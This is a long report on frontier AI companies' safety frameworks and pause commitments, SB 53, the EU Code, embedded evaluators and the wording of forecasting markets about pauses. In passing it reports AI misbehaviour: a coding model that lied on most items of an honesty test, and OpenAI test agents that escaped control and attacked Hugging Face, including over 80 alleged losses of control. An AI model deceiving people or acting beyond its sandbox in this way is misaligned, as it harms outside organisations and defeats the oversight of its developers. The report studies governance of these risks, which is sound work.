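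Other companies have reinterpreted which models a rule covers. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes one such case from the Midas Project's monitoring. In August 2025, xAI committed not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time, and said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objected that loss of control may be a greater risk with a coding agent.

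Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson said that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, then added that Google had carried out further safety evaluations. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher inferred that the updated mode had been running on this newer model. If so, Google had applied Gemini 3 Pro's evaluations to a different model. The inference is reasonable, but Google has not confirmed it.

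The xAI case is the easiest to judge because the threshold was a number and the model was well over it. xAI could avoid the threshold only by narrowing the class of models to which it applied. In OpenAI's case, the disagreement was about whether a requirement had an unstated condition, and readers had to compare four passages to form a view.

### What California law requires

Inside OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. Staff may report suspected violations, which OpenAI promises to investigate. As with release decisions, everyone involved works for the company or sits on its board. Gallagher quotes Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky on the pressure a company can face when it judges itself. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions, but said its old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare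 our systems lack relevant capabilities".

Before a model's release, no independent body can settle a dispute over whether the developer followed its framework. After release, the California Attorney General may be able to take the dispute to court under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. The governor signed the act on 29 September 2025, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025), and it took effect in January 2026.

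As enacted, SB 53 places these duties on the largest frontier developers:

- They must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, and they must follow it. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- They must review the framework at least once a year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.
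- They must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with the framework. The law makes an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue to recover it. The law also protects certain employees who report violations or serious dangers. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the law a low floor because a company may choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as the company does not violate the plan or lie about it.

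The Attorney General could have brought two claims under this law over GPT-5.3-Codex, one that OpenAI broke its framework and the other that it made a misleading statement when it said it was confident it had complied. The good-faith exception would help OpenAI only against the second claim, and only if its reading of the framework was sincere and reasonable. On the first claim, a court would have to decide what the framework required.

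There appears to have been no official finding for or against OpenAI on this complaint. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

SB 53 does little to protect a pause trigger. It doesn't require a developer to have one, and a developer that does can remove it by publishing the change and a justification. The developer can do this after a model has reached the threshold, although it could still owe penalties for an earlier breach. The 30-day rule makes amendments visible but may not cover reinterpretations, because a company that says it hasn't changed its framework has no new version to publish.

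Gallagher also doubts that the penalties deter anyone, given that investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion. The fine for a single violation is probably too small to deter such a company, although repeated violations could cost more and a public finding might do more harm than the fine. The policy analyst Dean Ball has defended the law's light touch because he thinks the technology changes too quickly for legislators to set good technical standards. That is a fair reason not to write thresholds into law, but it does not explain why the company should also judge whether it met its own thresholds.

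### What the EU Code asks before a developer proceeds

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to regulating a pause. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. In a letter urging California to align its rules with such standards, OpenAI (2025) said it intended to sign.

Signatories must set criteria for judging whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable, and include a safety margin. They may proceed with developing the model, putting it on the market or using it only if they find the risks acceptable. If they do not, or if they can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, they must reduce them before proceeding. This may mean restricting the model, withdrawing it, or adding safeguards and repeating the assessment.

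The Code therefore applies to development as well as release, and unlike California's law, it allows a developer to continue only if the developer has found the risk acceptable. But the developer still writes the criteria and makes the finding, so it could satisfy the Code without ever stopping if it concluded at every stage that the risk was acceptable. The Commission's AI Office can check these conclusions better than the public can, because signatories must give it their full framework and a report on each covered model.

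### Which of OpenAI's promises the law can enforce

In February the Midas Project argued that California's SB 53 had made OpenAI's Preparedness Framework legally binding. That argument became much harder to make on 28 May, when OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI designated this document, rather than the Preparedness Framework, as its SB 53 framework and as the public summary of its EU Code framework.

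| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest harm covered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage |
| Highest level of hacking ability | Critical: halt further development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | Tier 3: almost the same definition, but no halt |
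| Next level down | High: misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment | Tier 2: no specific requirement for these safeguards |
| Release | Only with safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk | Not while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels |
| Internal use | Covered at some levels | Covered "in some cases", for risks from models that evade oversight |

The Frontier Governance Framework covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework but contains fewer firm promises. OpenAI wrote there that a model may be approved for continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable. This implies that development should not continue otherwise, but the only outright prohibition is on deployment. The two promises most disputed in 2026, the halt at Critical and the misalignment safeguards at High, appear only in the Preparedness Framework.

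This probably protects OpenAI from penalties under SB 53 for breaking either of them after May. Even if OpenAI failed to halt Astra's development as the Critical clause required, the Attorney General would have to show that OpenAI had breached the legal framework, where the test is acceptable risk. A prosecutor could point out that OpenAI describes the two documents as jointly setting out its practices, but this argument looks weak because OpenAI clearly distinguished their legal roles.

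The Preparedness Framework still has some legal significance because SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. OpenAI could violate the law by falsely claiming to have followed a voluntary promise, and would be legally safer if it broke the promise openly.

Anthropic had made a similar division earlier. Just before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Gallagher, the compliance framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The pause commitment that Anthropic removed two months later was therefore not part of the document it had written to comply with the law.

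### The November suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents, not over GPT-5.3-Codex. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

In the complaint's introduction, the Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public it had robust monitoring and secure test environments, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". There, the Attorney General uses the alleged failure as evidence that OpenAI misled people, not as a breach of a published framework that the law required OpenAI to follow. SB 53 could still play a part in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law allows a plaintiff to rely on violations of other statutes.

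This route helps a prosecutor because consumer law covers promises in blog posts and interviews as well as those in a designated framework, and a nuisance claim depends on the danger to the public, regardless of what the company promised. Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* that the state wants money and a court order against OpenAI's risky testing. A court could therefore restrict that testing without deciding whether OpenAI had honoured a trigger.

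OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. In August OpenAI had asked California to extend SB 53 to the monitoring of models during training and evaluation (Goryachev 2026, *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53*). This change would bring much more of the work that a pause trigger is supposed to stop under the law.

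### Outside evaluators

Courts are slow, and neither the press nor a watchdog can inspect a training run. Some outside evaluators now have closer to the access they need to judge whether a developer followed its framework. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

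OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The power to redact or delay matters more in a dispute about a launch than in a general study of a model's behaviour. An evaluator that found a missing safeguard in launch week might be able to say so publicly only after customers had the model. The limits on scope matter too, since an assessor hired to study a model's reasoning may have no right to learn when the Safety Advisory Group first discussed a threshold. The comparison with bank examiners is generous to Anthropic, because examiners act for a regulator that can order a bank to change its conduct.

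METR's October 2026 review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report shows what such access can achieve. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

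METR could not confirm that the models were aligned. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. Its agreement with Anthropic is therefore useful evidence about the level of risk in July but weak evidence about later, more capable models.

METR's question was also different. It assessed whether the risk was low, whereas the Midas Project had asked in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute whether a company did what it promised. A company can keep all its promises and still take large risks, or break one without causing harm. The yearly outside check in Anthropic's policy does cover whether the company kept its promises, but Anthropic commissions it.

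Gallagher argues that auditing would not be enough while companies write their own standards, because an auditor who checked a company against an easy framework would probably find that it had complied. She contrasts this with financial accounting, where companies follow rules written by an independent board under a federal regulator. For GPT-5.3-Codex, though, an auditor with no power over the standard would still have helped if OpenAI had agreed beforehand to accept the auditor's interpretation of it.

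### What outsiders can see of a pause

Outsiders can establish some facts about a pause with near certainty, and for others they depend almost entirely on the developer.

| Subject | What outsiders can check | What they usually cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The date, price and terms of access | Earlier access for partners and testers |
| The rule | Published versions and lists of changes | Internal standards and unstated interpretations |
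| Determination | The announcement and its date | Drafts, objections, and when staff first suspected a crossing |
| Training | The company's statement that it paused or resumed | Which runs stopped, for how long, and what replaced them |
| Internal use | The company's description, and any harm to other organisations | How many staff and agents use the model, and with what permissions |

Anyone can confirm that OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, but outsiders would find it harder to confirm the pause itself. Even someone monitoring a data centre's electricity use could miss it, because a company can give the same chips to another project. A late release is also poor evidence of a pause, since models are late for many reasons.

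Outsiders sometimes learn of a developer's internal activity by accident. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, the public would have depended on OpenAI to disclose what they did.

Legal powers can be slow to produce evidence. In the complaint, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to provide details of all the incidents. OpenAI had allegedly answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. The company says it has engaged constructively with the office. If the case reaches the stage where each side must hand over evidence, the court may order OpenAI to produce more.

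Draft determinations are the hardest to see, although some relevant records should exist. OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. It also lets employees request a summary of a model's test results and the group's recommendation, except for highly sensitive information. If the group advised against a release, many employees could therefore know long before anyone outside the company did.

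## Forecasting questions already asked about pauses and thresholds

People who settle forecasting questions about pauses have to rely on what outsiders can see, mostly announcements and press reports. Such questions have appeared on public platforms since 2023. Metaculus combines its users' probabilities into a community forecast. Manifold users bet play money called mana (Ṁ), and whoever wrote a question normally settles it. Kalshi is an American real-money exchange whose contracts pay $1 if the event happens, so a price of 13 cents implies a probability of about 13%.

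### "All training runs above a certain size"

Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all...* (2024) opened in March 2024 and concerned a very broad pause. It would resolve Yes if, before 1 January 2026, one of the three companies announced that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size and cited safety reasons. The community forecast was 2.5% at one point, with 85 forecasters. It was about 0.3% in September 2025 and 0.1% in October. None of the companies appears to have announced such a pause in time, so the question should have resolved No.

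Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* covered the same outcome and resolved according to Metaculus. Its price was 12% at one point and 4% after more trading. Prices like these can stay too high for a long time because, to gain Ṁ12, a trader who bought No at 12% would tie up Ṁ88 until the question closed.

OpenAI's statement of 18 August 2026 came more than seven months after the question's deadline, but it is a good test of the wording. OpenAI was on the list of companies, announced the pause itself and gave safety reasons. Two weeks would have been long enough, since under the criteria "the length of the pause does not matter".

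The scope is much harder to judge. OpenAI wrote that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, a group it had defined by purpose, not size. The pause was also over by the time OpenAI disclosed it, whereas the question required a company to announce that it was pausing. The best argument for Yes is that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold while smaller training continued. That resembles a size limit, although OpenAI did not state one, and a limit on reinforcement learning need not apply to pre-training.

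The phrase "a certain size" is ambiguous. Suppose a company has four training runs under way, on 2,000, 5,000, 9,000 and 30,000 chips, and stops only the largest. It has stopped every run above 9,000 chips, so on one reading it has paused all runs above a certain size. On that reading, stopping the single largest run is always enough. On another, the company must name a limit and apply it to every larger run, including runs it has not started. The criteria did not specify which reading applied, or whether to measure size in chips, computing operations or parameters.

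"No" would have been the better resolution, because the word "all" suggests a general rule, whereas OpenAI had suspended particular pieces of work. But there would also have been a reasonable case for "Yes".

### Kalshi's question about any pause at all

Kalshi wrote a much broader question. Under its terms, *AIPAUSE*, the contract pays out if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind has "paused development or training on any model" for safety reasons. A pause in "any other AI research" also counts. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, a trading-site listing of the market, summarised the terms in one sentence, gave a deadline of 1 January 2027 and showed a price of 13%. In early June 2026, ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027* recorded 10%, with only about $5,000 traded in total.

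OpenAI's August announcement should have been enough for Yes under these terms, since the company had paused training on particular models and said it did so for safety. The terms set no minimum size or length for a pause, so a literal reader could claim a payout for far less. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's new monitoring tools can pause a model's activity automatically, and that Anthropic had built a similar tool. If such a tool interrupts a training run for an hour, a developer has arguably paused training on a model for safety reasons, though people who bought the contract at 10 cents are very unlikely to have had that in mind.

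The sources for verifying the outcome also differ. Kalshi's terms name the four companies and the New York Times, while Solflare's listing names only the New York Times. If a company announced a pause on its own website and the newspaper didn't report it, the pause might therefore count under the terms but not under the listing. According to Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market*, traders had already remarked that the question was subjective and depended on media coverage.

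The listing bars employees of the source organisations, and anyone with material non-public information, from trading. This is a sensible protection for other traders, but the price then leaves out what the best-informed people know, such as whether a developer has paused without announcing it.

24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported on 10 October that Polymarket, another real-money market, gave a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month. The article took this to mean that Anthropic might halt training within weeks, with consequences for the whole chip supply chain. That reading depends on the market's rules. A 40% chance was extraordinary if Anthropic had to stop all its training, but unremarkable if a short pause in one run was enough, given what OpenAI had done in August. Anthropic announced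 a pause on 30 November, after the deadline, but it applied to releases, not training.

### Whether a commitment caused a pause

Oliver Habryka and Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, disagreed in October 2023 about how far Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing. Hubinger thought the policy's security commitments had a reasonable chance of leading to a pause, and suggested a prediction market. Habryka then created a Manifold market, *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments (as of Oct. 28 2023) cause them...*, on whether the commitments would make Anthropic pause scaling for at least a month. Its probability was 35% at one point, later 21%, and then 11% after further trading.

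The market was to resolve Yes only if Anthropic delayed scaling, or developing more powerful systems, "as a result of those security commitments". The judges would therefore have to know what Anthropic would have done without the commitments. Companies also postpone training runs because chips arrive late, data needs more work or an earlier run has gone badly. Suppose Anthropic had planned a run for March but started it in May, when both the chips and the security controls were first ready. The commitments would have forbidden a March start, but the missing chips would have prevented one anyway.

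A commitment can also work without causing any pause. If Anthropic's managers know they can't train the next model until security improves, they may hire engineers early and have the controls ready on time. Something like this seems to have happened before Claude Opus 4. The market would resolve No in that case, just as it would if Anthropic had ignored the policy. Conversely, it would resolve Yes if Anthropic paused for a month or two, made a token effort and resumed. One commenter thought this fairly likely, but put the chance of a pause long enough to solve the problems at about 5%.

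Habryka and Hubinger were to settle the question by agreement. They were good choices because they knew the policy well and had taken opposite sides. If they disagreed, Habryka would ask five other people in order, moving to the next if one didn't respond within about a day. Third on the list was Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic. In November 2025 he and Habryka publicly disagreed about whether Anthropic was meeting its security commitments, so he would no longer be an obvious tie-breaker.

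Expert, balanced judges are not much help if they lack the facts. Hubinger said at the outset that he did not know whether Anthropic would announce an internal pause. As an employee, he might learn of a pause he was not permitted to disclose, and even an unexplained Yes vote would reveal it. Habryka would have only public evidence. Both could therefore vote No after a pause had happened, because Habryka would not know about it and Hubinger could not reveal it.

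Traders also asked whether a pause would still count if Anthropic replaced its October 2023 commitments. The answer was that it could if the new commitments were roughly "strictly stronger", but not if Anthropic had changed the originals in various directions, because then they would not really have mattered. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy many times, narrowed its protection against insiders and withdrawn the promise to pause, so a pause now would probably not count under that answer.

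The market was to stay open until Anthropic reached ASL-4 or both judges thought the answer was unlikely to change. Hubinger had proposed waiting for ASL-4 because it would be clear only then whether a security-related pause had occurred during ASL-3. Since February 2026, Anthropic has not used a numbered safety level to decide when it must pause, so the ASL-4 condition may never be met. The judges could reasonably resolve the market No now.

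People still dispute whether the old policy could have caused a pause. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant argued that the old policy had never made clear when Anthropic would pause, because the most important condition was whether the company's leadership thought a pause was a good idea. If so, even a pause that followed the policy's wording would have resulted mainly from the leadership's judgement.

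### Two markets on whether a model was ASL-3

Zvi Mowshowitz created Manifold's *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3* and promised to resolve it using his best judgement, giving a lot of weight to Anthropic's statements. His definition, taken from Anthropic's 2023 policy, covered systems that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or that had "low-level autonomous capabilities". The equivalent market for 2024 had stood at 13%.

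On 22 May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without determining that the model required them. A trader bought Ṁ2,750 of Yes and asked Mowshowitz to resolve the market. Another objected that the question was about a model's capabilities, not the safeguards its developer had applied, and a third saw too little evidence for Yes. One reply was that if Anthropic had to apply the precautions, the model was ASL-3, because "that's how actual danger works!" The market resolved Yes on 23 May.

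That resolution is defensible, but the reply supports it only weakly, because a developer may apply safeguards to a model that turns out to be harmless. The second part of the definition is a better argument for Yes. Mowshowitz had interpreted low-level autonomy as enough to tempt reasonable people to give a model real tasks with real stakes, and by May 2025 programmers were already doing that with coding agents. On that basis, the market could have resolved Yes whatever Anthropic eventually concluded about biological weapons.

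The speed of the decision is harder to defend. Someone had asked whether the market would wait for Anthropic's own judgement of a model released late in the year, and the answer was yes, unless the result was obvious. The result did not seem obvious, since Anthropic had just announced that it did not know.

The other market, Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3*, used the same definition but required Anthropic or its leaders to assert "clearly, credibly, and without hedging" before the end of 2025 that one of their systems was ASL-3. The market stood at 72% before the launch of Opus 4.

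After the launch, the question's creator planned to resolve it Yes the next morning unless somebody objected. A trader quoted Anthropic's statement that it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the relevant threshold. The creator then decided to wait for Anthropic's final determination, because the statement was the kind of significant hedging the question excluded.

The creator was right to reconsider. If the question hadn't included the phrase "without hedging", the headline of Anthropic's announcement would probably have been enough for Yes. Even so, the price of Yes was 89% afterwards. Traders may have expected a clear statement from Anthropic later in the year or leniency from the creator, and we can't tell which from the price. If Anthropic made no unhedged statement by 31 December, the question had to resolve No under its own text, however many models the company had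 released under ASL-3 by then.

### A major company that pauses or limits development

Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* is open until the end of 2026. To resolve yes, a company must announce a pause or "meaningful limitation" on AI development, cite safety as the primary reason and take some concrete action. The price was 25%, but only three people had traded, with Ṁ120 between them, so it is weak evidence of what informed people expect.

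The criteria don't define how large a limitation must be to count as meaningful. Their examples of concrete action are halting the training of specific models, delaying product releases, and spending less on AI research. These examples suggest quite a low standard, since developers often delay releases. But the criteria also exclude safety measures taken "without pausing development". A company that postpones a launch while its researchers carry on as before therefore matches one of the examples but arguably also falls under the exclusion.

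The definition of a major company is harder to apply. It requires a market capitalisation above $100 billion or annual revenue above $50 billion. Market capitalisation is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, and the term normally refers to companies whose shares trade on a stock exchange. OpenAI has no market capitalisation in this sense, since its $730 billion valuation comes from what a few investors paid in a private sale. If the creator insists on the usual meaning, OpenAI, one of the most important AI developers in the world, counted as a major tech company in August only if its annual revenue was above $50 billion.

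The question's creator probably did not intend to count only listed companies, and could sensibly treat a private valuation as equivalent, but the criteria don't say so. They also don't specify when to measure a company's size. Anthropic was private when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April, and its shares were trading by the time it delayed the release of its new advanced models on 30 November. If only listed companies count, the same action by Anthropic could have met the definition in November but not in April.

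The November delay is the strongest argument for resolving the market Yes. Anthropic announced it publicly, gave safety and security as the reason, and held back products. The specific example of delayed releases should probably override the general exclusion. A trader who bet on No could still point out that Anthropic's chief executive rejected a pause in AI development around the same time.

### Faults that recur

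The most common fault is undefined scope. The questions about pauses don't specify how much work has to stop, so the same events in 2026 would have counted as a pause under some wordings but not others. The table compares three of these questions as if each had been open at the time.

| Event in 2026 | Metaculus: all runs above a certain size | Kalshi: any model or research | Manifold: major company |
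|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some work on Astra, 7 August | No | Yes | Yes, if OpenAI is "major" |
| OpenAI discloses its two-week pause and the hold on its largest run, 18 August | Probably no | Yes | Yes, if OpenAI is "major" |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | No | Doubtful, since it withheld a release | Probably, if OpenAI is "major" |
| Anthropic delays new advanced models, 30 November | No | Doubtful, for the same reason | Probably yes |

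A forecaster could therefore have predicted all four events correctly and still lost money by misjudging how somebody would read the word "pause".

Most of the questions also rely on announcements. A company can pause without telling anyone, or disclose a pause only when it is over, as OpenAI did in August. If the resolver relies on the press, small differences in wording can decide the outcome. The headline of The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) suggested a general stop. The article reported that OpenAI was pausing "some internal work" on Astra, while its search-engine description said OpenAI was pausing development of the model. Eleven days after that first announcement, ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) included the qualifier "some" in its headline.

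Some questions count a pause only if it had a particular cause, and these clauses vary in how hard they are to resolve. Under the Metaculus wording, a company only had to cite safety reasons, which anyone can check. Kalshi's terms require the pause to have been "for safety reasons", so a resolver might have to decide whether the company was telling the truth. Habryka's market required a judgement about what would have happened without a particular set of promises. An older question, *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023), had a similar problem because it required a company to pause a model "because they detect dangerous capabilities". It resolved No for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in January 2025, without testing the clause. OpenAI's pause of some work on Astra in August 2026 would have met the clause fairly clearly. The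 two-week pause probably would not have, because its most likely cause was the attack on Hugging Face.

Finally, a question may depend on a term that the company can redefine. In the 2023 policy, ASL-3 was a classification for AI systems. By 2025, Anthropic used the name mainly for a set of safeguards, which it could apply to a model whose abilities were uncertain. According to GovAI, the name still refers to protections in version 3.0 of the policy. The traders who argued about Opus 4 disagreed partly about which meaning to use. Forecasters on a companion market, Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-4 or higher*, were betting on a level that the market's description called "not yet defined".

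Some question creators guarded against a company changing its definitions while a question was open. Manifold's *When will Anthropic first train an AI system that they claim qualifies* tied the definition to version 1.0 of the safety levels, and allowed for annulment a year after any announcement of a policy that would prevent Anthropic from disclosing the answer. Manifold's *When will there first be an AI system that qualifies as ASL-3* used the same version and allowed for a one-week poll if people reasonably disagreed about whether a source was credible. Its answer options were calendar quarters, and it resolved to "Other". But once Anthropic had moved on from version 1.0, it had little reason to announce whether any model met the old definition.

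## How to write a forecasting question that resolves

The questions already asked about pauses failed mainly because of their wording, which the writer controls. Two people who disagree about whether OpenAI behaved well over Astra can still agree on how a well-written question about it should resolve.

### The clairvoyance test

Forecasters can check a question by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every future fact. The question passes if the clairvoyant could settle it without asking what the writer meant. The test comes from decision analysis, the study of how to make choices under uncertainty. Ronald Howard described it in 1988 in *Decision Analysis*. His clairvoyant had access to all future newspapers and instrument readings. In his later teaching, the clairvoyant had perfect knowledge but no judgement.

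The test is useful because the clairvoyant knows the facts but doesn't interpret the question. They would know which of OpenAI's training runs stopped on each day of August 2026, how many chips each run used and who ordered the stop. They still couldn't say whether OpenAI had "paused development", because that depends on what the question's writer meant by the phrase.

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* gives "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example of a question that struggles to pass. It recommends replacing such a question with several that anyone can check. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* points out that "Will Waymo expand to London?" could refer to a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, which could come months apart.

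As well as passing the test, a question about a pause must be one that a stranger can settle from public documents. A clairvoyant could say whether half of OpenAI's training chips will stand idle for a week in 2027, but the question would be useless on a forecasting platform because nobody else outside the company could find out. Metaculus rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they are important enough to justify the work.

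### What Metaculus advises on sources, wording and annulment

If a question names a source, Metaculus assumes that the writer wants the true answer and is using the source to approximate it. If the source disappears, Metaculus tries to replace it with an equivalent. A writer asking about pauses should usually override this default, because the company may be the only one that knows the true answer. The question should cover what the developer publicly reports, and its headline should make that clear. "Will OpenAI report that it stopped training?" is narrower than "Will OpenAI stop training?", but a resolver can check it.

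In its checklist for approving questions, Metaculus warns against making the outcome depend on somebody saying particular words, as in a question about when a losing presidential candidate will concede. People under pressure often choose vague words, and forecasters then argue about what the words meant. Developers also use vague words when they write that they "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a threshold. Metaculus makes an exception for formal or well-defined terms, which probably covers the thresholds in a safety framework. The question writer should still list the softer phrases in advance and say how each one counts.

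Metaculus can cancel a question in two ways, and forecasters get no score in either case. It resolves a question as Ambiguous if the facts are unclear. It annuls a question if the facts are clear but the criteria don't fit them, or if an assumption behind the question has failed. Suppose a company stops three of its four training runs. If newspapers disagree about whether the runs stopped, the question is Ambiguous. If everyone agrees on the facts but the criteria never defined "pause", Metaculus may have to annul it.

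Metaculus can also clarify a question while it is open, but it prefers to do so early. A later clarification that changes the meaning can hurt people who made forecasts under the original wording.

### Why a single yes-or-no question misleads

Suppose a market on whether a developer will honour a pause trigger next year is priced at 6%. Traders may think there is a 30% chance that the developer will declare a trigger and a 20% chance that it will honour the trigger if it does, which gives 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. But very different beliefs can lead to the same price.

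| Chance that the developer declares a trigger | Chance that it then honours the trigger | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 100% | 6% |
| 10% | 60% | 6% |
| 30% | 20% | 6% |
| 60% | 10% | 6% |

A developer in the top row always keeps its word, while one in the bottom row nearly always breaks it. The price gives almost no information about whether the developer can be trusted.

The rate at which developers honour triggers also depends on the denominator. Suppose 100 models truly cross a threshold, and developers declare 50 of the crossings and honour the trigger for 40 of them. They have honoured 80% of the declared triggers but only 40% of the crossed ones. A developer can raise its score on declared triggers by declaring fewer crossings. If developers declared only the 20 crossings for which they already had safeguards, and honoured all 20, they would honour 100% of the declared triggers but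 only 20% of the crossed ones. Nobody can count the true crossings, so a question set needs to treat declaration as a separate outcome.

Mistakes in resolution cause a further problem, particularly for unlikely events. Suppose the true chance of a pause is 5%, and the resolver gets the answer wrong 10% of the time. The question resolves Yes if there is a pause and the resolver is right, or if there is no pause and the resolver is wrong:

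0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.045 + 0.095 = 0.14

A good forecaster should therefore say 14%, almost three times the chance of a pause. About two-thirds of the Yes resolutions would be mistakes. With the same error rate, a true chance of 1% leads to a forecast of 10.8% and a true chance of 10% leads to 18%, so a tenfold increase in the true chance less than doubles the forecast.

Errors may also all go in one direction. If the resolver never records a pause that didn't happen but misses one real pause in ten, the right forecast for a pause with a true probability of 5% falls to 4.5%. A resolver is more likely to miss real pauses if the question depends on companies' announcements, and more likely to resolve Yes wrongly if the question's definition of "pause" is vague.

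### Conditional questions and annulment

A conditional question separates honouring a trigger from declaring one. Forecasters estimate the chance of a response if a declaration happens. If there is no declaration, the platform annuls the question.

Metaculus offers conditional pairs, which combine a parent question with a child question. Forecasters predict the child's outcome twice, once assuming the parent resolves Yes and once assuming it resolves No. When the parent resolves, Metaculus annuls the forecast whose assumption was false and later scores the other one.

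Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) asked whether the labs would jointly commit, before 2026, to constrain their AI's capabilities. It was the parent question in a conditional pair, and the child question asked when artificial general intelligence would arrive. The pair's 15 forecasters put that date at 16 May 2030 if the labs made the statement and 15 April 2028 if they did not. The parent resolved No, so Metaculus annulled the 2030 forecast.

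So nobody will find out whether the 25-month gap was sensible. The parent's forecast had fallen to 0.5% before it closed, so forecasters had little reason to think hard about the Yes branch, which would be scored only if the parent resolved Yes. The gap also wasn't an estimate of how much a joint statement would delay AI, because labs might be more willing to sign one if progress were already slower.

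If forecasters expect a developer to stop training in 20% of the cases where it declares a threshold, that does not mean the declaration causes the stop. The developer may declare a threshold mainly when it has already decided to slow down.

Forecasters can also work out a conditional probability from two ordinary questions. If the chance of a declaration is 30%, and the chance of a declaration followed by a stop is 6%, then the chance of a stop given a declaration is 6% divided by 30%, or 20%. But small errors can change the answer a lot. If the 6% should have been 4% or 8%, the answer would be 13% or 27%. If the chance of a declaration is only 3% and the combined chance is 0.6%, the same two-point error could put the answer anywhere from zero to 87%. A conditional question is better for rare triggers, even though the platform will usually annul it.

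### Drafting choices

The writer should name the document, its version and its date, and copy the relevant wording into the question, because developers revise these documents. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. OpenAI has two published frameworks and, Axios reported, was rewriting the main one while the Astra case was still open. If a developer later drops the threshold, statements made before then should still count, and the writer should cover the change in a separate question.

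That separate question is necessary because a developer can comply with a rule by amending it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that Anthropic's policy always allowed this. The question also needs to define a "change". On 11 August, the tracking service ConductAtlas (2026) logged an update to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, but the only difference was one modified sentence, which reflected a new featured article on the page. A useful question would count only a change to the wording of a listed threshold or its required response. Anthropic promises to record all changes in a log, which is a convenient source for questions about its policy.

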